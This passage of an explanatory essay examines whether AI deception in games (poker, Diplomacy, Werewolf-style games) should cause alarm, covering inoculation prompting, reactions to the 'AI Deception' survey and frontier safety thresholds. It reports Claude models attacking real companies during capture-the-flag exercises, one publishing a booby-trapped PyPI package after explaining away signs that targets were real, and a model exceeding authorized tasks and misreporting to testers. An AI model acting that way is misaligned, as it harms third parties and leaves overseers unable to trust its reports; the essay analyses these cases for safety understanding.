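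Tan and colleagues explain this by how surprising the training answers are to the model. Training adjusts a model until it gives the answers in the training data. If an instruction already makes a bad answer likely, the model needs only a small adjustment to produce it. Training has to change the model more broadly when nothing in the prompt explains the bad answer, for instance by making the model more malicious. The same explanation covers an earlier finding that training on insecure code leads to less harmful behavior elsewhere when the user in the training examples asks for the code for educational purposes.

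By this reasoning, the rules of Werewolf may inoculate a model against becoming dishonest elsewhere. A model prompted with "you are a werewolf, stay hidden" can be expected to lie about its role, so training on such lies should have little effect on its honesty outside the game. The crewmates that Sarkar and colleagues trained would be more worrying than the impostors. Their role gave them nothing to hide, but they learned to make up evidence because it was persuasive, and their prompt did less to explain that behavior.

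This is a prediction, and the inoculation experiments did not involve games. They also used fixed sets of example answers, whereas a model in a game usually learns from winning and losing.

The same experiments suggest that training can spread misbehavior even from harmless examples. Tan and colleagues trained models to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and this too produced some emergent misalignment. So training on a bluff that people regard as innocent could still spread misbehavior, because what the model learns depends on how it interprets the bluff.

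The other is that the behavior may remain and appear under the right prompt. Models trained to write insecure code with an inoculation prompt could still show broad misalignment when a test prompt said "You write insecure code", even though that sentence did not appear in their training and mentioned no other harmful behavior. Similarly, a model trained to lie in games might be honest in ordinary use but lie when a conversation resembles a game.

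For permission to work, the model also has to respond to it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper on the technique, reports that the instructions that best elicit the bad behavior before training are also the best at preventing it afterwards. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the instructions often failed to elicit it, possibly because the untrained model refused harmful requests. The researchers tried ten rewordings, and the most effective was "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor." It is at least suggestive that this was a request to play a part.

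Inoculation, however, involves instructing a model to produce the behavior, not just allowing it. Poker's rules allow bluffing but don't call for it, and LieCraft lets players choose their role. A separate experiment could test whether permission protects a model as well as an instruction does. It would train copies of a model on the same lies, telling some to lie, others only that they may, and the rest nothing, and then compare their honesty in unrelated tasks.

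### When a model takes reality for a game

Limiting deception to games makes a system safe only if the system can tell when it is in a game. In 2026 Anthropic found several cases in which its models failed to make this distinction. Most of the cases involved breaking into computers, but the same reasoning applies, because a security exercise can permit an attack just as a game can permit a lie.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's Claude models attacked three real organizations during "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that had built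 the exercises.

Three models were involved, and they dealt differently with signs that their targets were real.

- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its simulated target, so it attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, its written reasoning eventually recognized that the system was real. In two of them, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. It did not stop in any of them.
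- Claude Mythos 5 wrote a booby-trapped software package and published it in PyPI, the public registry for the programming language Python, under a name that the fictional company's staff had instructions to install. Fifteen real computers downloaded and ran it.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a real company's application. It then noticed that the machine belonged to an account unconnected with the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

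Early in its reasoning, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was fake, because it didn't recognize the authorities that had certified its connections and because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. Both the certificates and the date were genuine. When real computers later installed its package, it took them to be actors in the simulation.

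These cases seem at first to support the argument from permission. The models were instructed to attack, believed that everyone concerned had agreed to it, and did what an obedient system with the same beliefs would have done. Anthropic argues similarly that it saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic is defending its own product, but its prompt did give the models false information.

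The argument covers some of the conduct less well, though. Once Opus 4.7 had recognized that it was attacking a real company, it either no longer held the belief that excused the attack or kept it only by explaining away the evidence. Honest and dishonest systems might well behave differently from that point, so what a model does next is far better evidence of its propensities than anything it did before. Mythos 5 is harder to judge. It considered the right question but answered it with poor reasons that happened to let it continue. Anthropic itself thinks that the lengths the model went to "fall short of ideal behavior", whatever it believed. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it tried several ways of getting money for a phone number before it found an email provider that didn't require one.

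Anthropic notes that only the newest of the three models stopped, but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. In a later report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it added a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Mistakes this severe therefore seem rare, though models seldom have both an instruction to attack and an unnoticed connection to the internet.

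The same kind of mistake could lead a model to lie. Suppose a company uses a model to negotiate with suppliers, and the model mistakes the messages for one of the bargaining games it met in training. It might bluff about a rival offer, as that game would allow, and the supplier would believe it. The model would be following a sound rule in a situation where it doesn't apply, which would count in favor of its character, but the supplier would still have lost money.

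An experimenter could test whether a model lies only in games by giving it the same negotiation several times and changing only the signs of whether it is real. If the model lies when the negotiation looks like a game and stops when it looks real, its lies in games do not show a general readiness to deceive. The experimenter would still have to find out how much evidence the model needs before it treats a negotiation as real, and whether it asks when the signs are unclear.

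## Whether deception in games meets the conditions set for alarm

When Park and colleagues published the final version of their survey *AI Deception* in the journal *Patterns* in May 2024, news outlets reported that AI had learned to deceive people. Much of the evidence came from games. Whether it justified alarm depends on what an AI system would have to do to warrant it, and people who disagreed about the survey often applied different conditions.

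### What the public heard

Peter Park, the survey's first author, told Courthouse News that Meta's account of an honest Diplomacy player struck him as "suspiciously rosy and overconfident", because betrayal is such an important part of the game. After reading the transcripts, he said that CICERO had become "a master of deception", and Live Science used the phrase in the headline of its article *'Master of deception'*.

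Some of the coverage went further than the survey. Live Science described the bluffs and feints as "cheating at games", although poker and StarCraft allow them. AFP's *AI systems are already deceiving us* (2024) began by saying that current AI systems "designed to be honest" had developed a skill for deception. Among the single-game programs, that description fits only CICERO. Williams wrote in *AI systems are getting better at tricking us* (MIT Technology Review, 2024) that AlphaStar became so good at feinting that it defeated 99.8% of human players. Park and colleagues had claimed only that feints helped, and they had little evidence for that. But Williams also wrote that the models have no intent and "mindlessly" find ways to reach the goals they are given.

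According to AFP, Meta did not contest the claim about CICERO's deceptions. It replied that CICERO was purely a research project, that the models could only play Diplomacy, and that Meta had no plans to use the research in its products. This reasonably answers the worry that CICERO might deceive people elsewhere, but it doesn't address whether Meta had described the program accurately.

### A rule for every system that can deceive

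The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans those at the highest level and imposes special requirements on those at the next, called high-risk. Park and colleagues want regulators to put any system capable of deception into one of these two levels by default. Park said in a statement printed by SciTechDaily that they recommend the high-risk level if a ban is "politically infeasible at the current moment".

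Under the high-risk requirements in *AI Deception*, developers would have to assess the risks and disclose them to users, give regulators technical documentation before release, and keep automatic logs of what the system does. They would also have to report incidents, watch for deceptive behavior, and maintain backup systems that could correct it. The law should also make them delay release until reliable safety tests show that the system is trustworthy.

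Park and colleagues extend their concern to single-game programs. In an article for The Conversation, they call it "short-sighted" to regard programs like CICERO as benign, because of what the research could lead to. They also suggest that an ethics board might have steered Meta toward a cooperative game. But players in a cooperative game have less reason to lie, so it would have been a weaker test of whether Meta could keep a program honest when lying could help it win.

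The rule is hard to apply to poker because, taken literally, it would require the developers of a poker program to report its bluffs to a regulator. Another of the survey's proposals, "bot-or-not" laws that would require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, fits the game cases better. Such a law would have addressed the belief of CICERO's opponents that all the other players were human, which was the one false impression they had not accepted by agreeing to play.

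### Why scientists disagreed

The Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, published five of them in *expert reaction to paper suggesting AI systems are already skilled at deceiving*.

Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh objected that bluffing and backstabbing are normal in poker and Diplomacy. He said human players know they might be deceived, and should know that an AI opponent can deceive them too. He supported requiring disclosure of AI systems, but was less convinced that the ability to deceive creates a risk of losing control over them. Daniel Chavez Heras of King's College London thought the programs were doing what their designers built them to do. He asked who was more deceptive, a system that had learned to excel at such games or a company that said it wouldn't lie to win.

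Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds found the survey convincing, given its functional definition of deception. He was not surprised that programs trained on games of deception had learned to deceive. Heba Sailem of King's College London worried that systems might develop deceptive strategies even when trained to uphold moral standards, and cited CICERO as an example. Harin Sellahewa of the University of Buckingham said the survey gave too little detail about the guardrails to show whether the systems had overstepped their limits or their developers had set those limits badly.

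These opinions conflict less than they seem to, because Cohn can be right that the programs produce false beliefs even if Rovatsos is right that the rules allowed it.

The linguist Emily Bender and the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell were much harsher in their episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. Mitchell said that a program trained on Diplomacy was "working as intended" when it misled people. But she credited Park and colleagues with finding conversations that contradicted Meta's claims, and she criticized Meta for selecting "truthful" training data with an automated method whose accuracy it had not reported. Bender doubted that CICERO matched its messages to its next moves at all, but she was wrong, since that was the purpose of CICERO's intents.

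Their best objection is to the survey's language. The survey first says that its definition of deception does not require beliefs or desires, then describes programs as if they had both. "Premeditated deception" and "expert liar" are claims about what CICERO intended and knew, and evidence that people ended up with false beliefs cannot establish them.

### Conditions published since 2023

Several researchers and companies have tried to say in advance which AI capabilities would be dangerous. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists deception among nine dangerous capabilities of general-purpose models. It describes deception as the skills needed to deceive humans, such as constructing believable false statements, predicting how a lie will affect someone, and keeping track of what to withhold, along with the ability to impersonate a human effectively.

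Skill at deception is an ability, and Shevlane and colleagues treat a model's propensity to use its abilities harmfully as a separate matter that needs separate tests. They propose treating a model as highly dangerous if its combined capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues the wrong goals. Extreme harm here means harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Under this rule, skill at deception counts as a capability but is not enough for alarm by itself, because a program that can only bet could not do damage of that kind.

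Google's conditions are also mostly about ability, although Google DeepMind (2025) describes "deceptive alignment" in terms that suggest an inclination, as the risk that an autonomous system deliberately undermines human control. Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google watches for a basic level of "instrumental reasoning", roughly the ability to work out means to an end, at which a model could undermine human control if nobody took further precautions. Google called these levels exploratory and did not say how much of this risk it would accept. The next version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), still relies on capability levels.

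The September 2025 version also covers "harmful manipulation". According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), this means "powerful manipulative capabilities" that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings. Google told Axios that its tests include studies with human participants. Fooling another language model in Werewolf would be weak evidence that a model meets this condition.

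OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also tracks areas of capability. The April 2025 revision removed persuasion from the dangers the framework covers, a change that some critics singled out, according to Fortune (2025). Persuasion is broader than deception, since people can also persuade with the truth, but removing it did change a published condition.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes closest to naming an inclination, because it focuses on a model's behavior, namely deceiving its evaluators. In its example, a model hides its dangerous knowledge of weapons during testing, the developer releases it widely, and a terrorist uses it to create a contagious pathogen. The deception matters because it invalidates the tests that other safety decisions depend on.

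### How the game cases compare

The table shows how well the game cases meet six conditions drawn from these documents and from the survey's critics. The last column covers language models playing social-deduction games.

| Condition | Pluribus | AlphaStar | CICERO | Language-model players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Yes |
| Produces false beliefs | Probably | Not shown | Yes | Yes, mostly in other models |
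| Knowingly false | No | Not shown | Not shown | Sometimes |
| Outside the rules | No | No | Unclear | Almost never |
| Against the developer's instructions | No | No | Partly | No |
| Aimed at the system's own overseers | No | No | No | No sign of it |

Pluribus's opponents probably misjudged some of its hands, though nobody measured their beliefs. Its bluffs were not knowingly false because a bet is not a statement. The entries for AlphaStar are uncertain because Park and colleagues do not identify a particular feint, and the program may have copied any feints from human games.

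CICERO's clearest deception was its recurring excuse that it had not seen a message in time. The program learned the excuse from human players, but Meta built the filter that had kept it from mentioning its attack, so the deception was only partly learned. Nobody has shown that CICERO internally represented any of its statements as false. It is unclear whether CICERO broke the rules, but only because it passed as a human, which Diplomacy's rules don't address.

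Whether CICERO defied its developers depends on which instructions count. By one developer's account, it did not live up to Meta's public claim that it would never intentionally backstab its allies. But most of its misleading conduct stayed within the limits Meta had built, which supports Sellahewa's suspicion that the limits were the problem.

The evidence for meeting the "knowingly false" condition is strongest for language-model players. The best example is Harper's claim to be the Investigator in Blood on the Clocktower, because the model had been given Harper's real role and had planned the deception with a teammate. These players still meet the condition only "sometimes", because their other false statements may be mistakes or vague talk.

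A language model came closest to breaking a rule in the scenario based on Secret Hitler, where a fictional law forbade lying in speeches, though the prompt almost invited the model to break it. There is no sign that the models were deceiving the researchers, although successful deception would leave none. Several models wrote down their plans in private notes that the researchers could read.

### Have the goalposts moved?

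Anyone unimpressed by these cases may be accused of moving the goalposts, which means changing the condition for concern after a system has met it. The accusation is fair only if they accepted the condition before the system met it.

The conditions that Shevlane and colleagues published in May 2023 came too late for Pluribus, AlphaStar and CICERO, which had already played their best-known games, and they concern general-purpose models. A critic who had said earlier that any program that learned to mislead people would be alarming could not now dismiss Pluribus as "just poker". But that would have been a poor condition, because game theorists had known since the 1940s that good poker players must bluff.

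Suppose someone had instead said they would be alarmed by a program that deceives people despite its developers' efforts to keep it honest. They would have to take CICERO more seriously. Replying that Diplomacy allows lying would change their condition after the fact, because it was about what the developers wanted, not what the game's rules allowed. They could fairly reply that Meta had made only a partial effort to keep CICERO honest.

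The charge is strongest for language models. In GPT-6 Astra's Clocktower game, the players made a believable false claim, predicted how it would affect others, and withheld what would have exposed it, which fits much of Shevlane and colleagues' description. That description has no exception for games, so a person who accepted it in 2023 cannot reject this evidence merely because the rules allowed lying. They can still point out that the description refers to deceiving humans, whereas Astra deceived another model, and that skill at deception was never meant to be enough for alarm.

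In none of the four cases did a model deceive its evaluators, so people who named that as their condition for alarm can remain calm about these games without changing their standard. OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its conditions would be evidence of a changed standard only if a game-playing model had already met the old condition.

People raising the alarm can also change what they mean by deception. Park and colleagues adopt a definition that requires only learned behavior and false beliefs, and Pluribus may well meet it. If they then use the same word to suggest premeditation or a failure of control, they are claiming the third and fifth conditions on evidence for only the first two. According to AFP, Park replies to people who call him a doomsayer that deception is no big deal only if AI's deceptive abilities stay near their current level. This is a sensible argument about future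 abilities, but it doesn't establish anything about CICERO's intentions.

Some AI conduct outside games in 2026 comes closer to meeting the conditions that the game cases don't. In September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after testing it. In those tests, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model went beyond its authorized tasks and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* describes the model as dishonest with its testers. The testers were its overseers and had not agreed to receive false reports, but the news coverage does not establish whether the model represented those reports as false.
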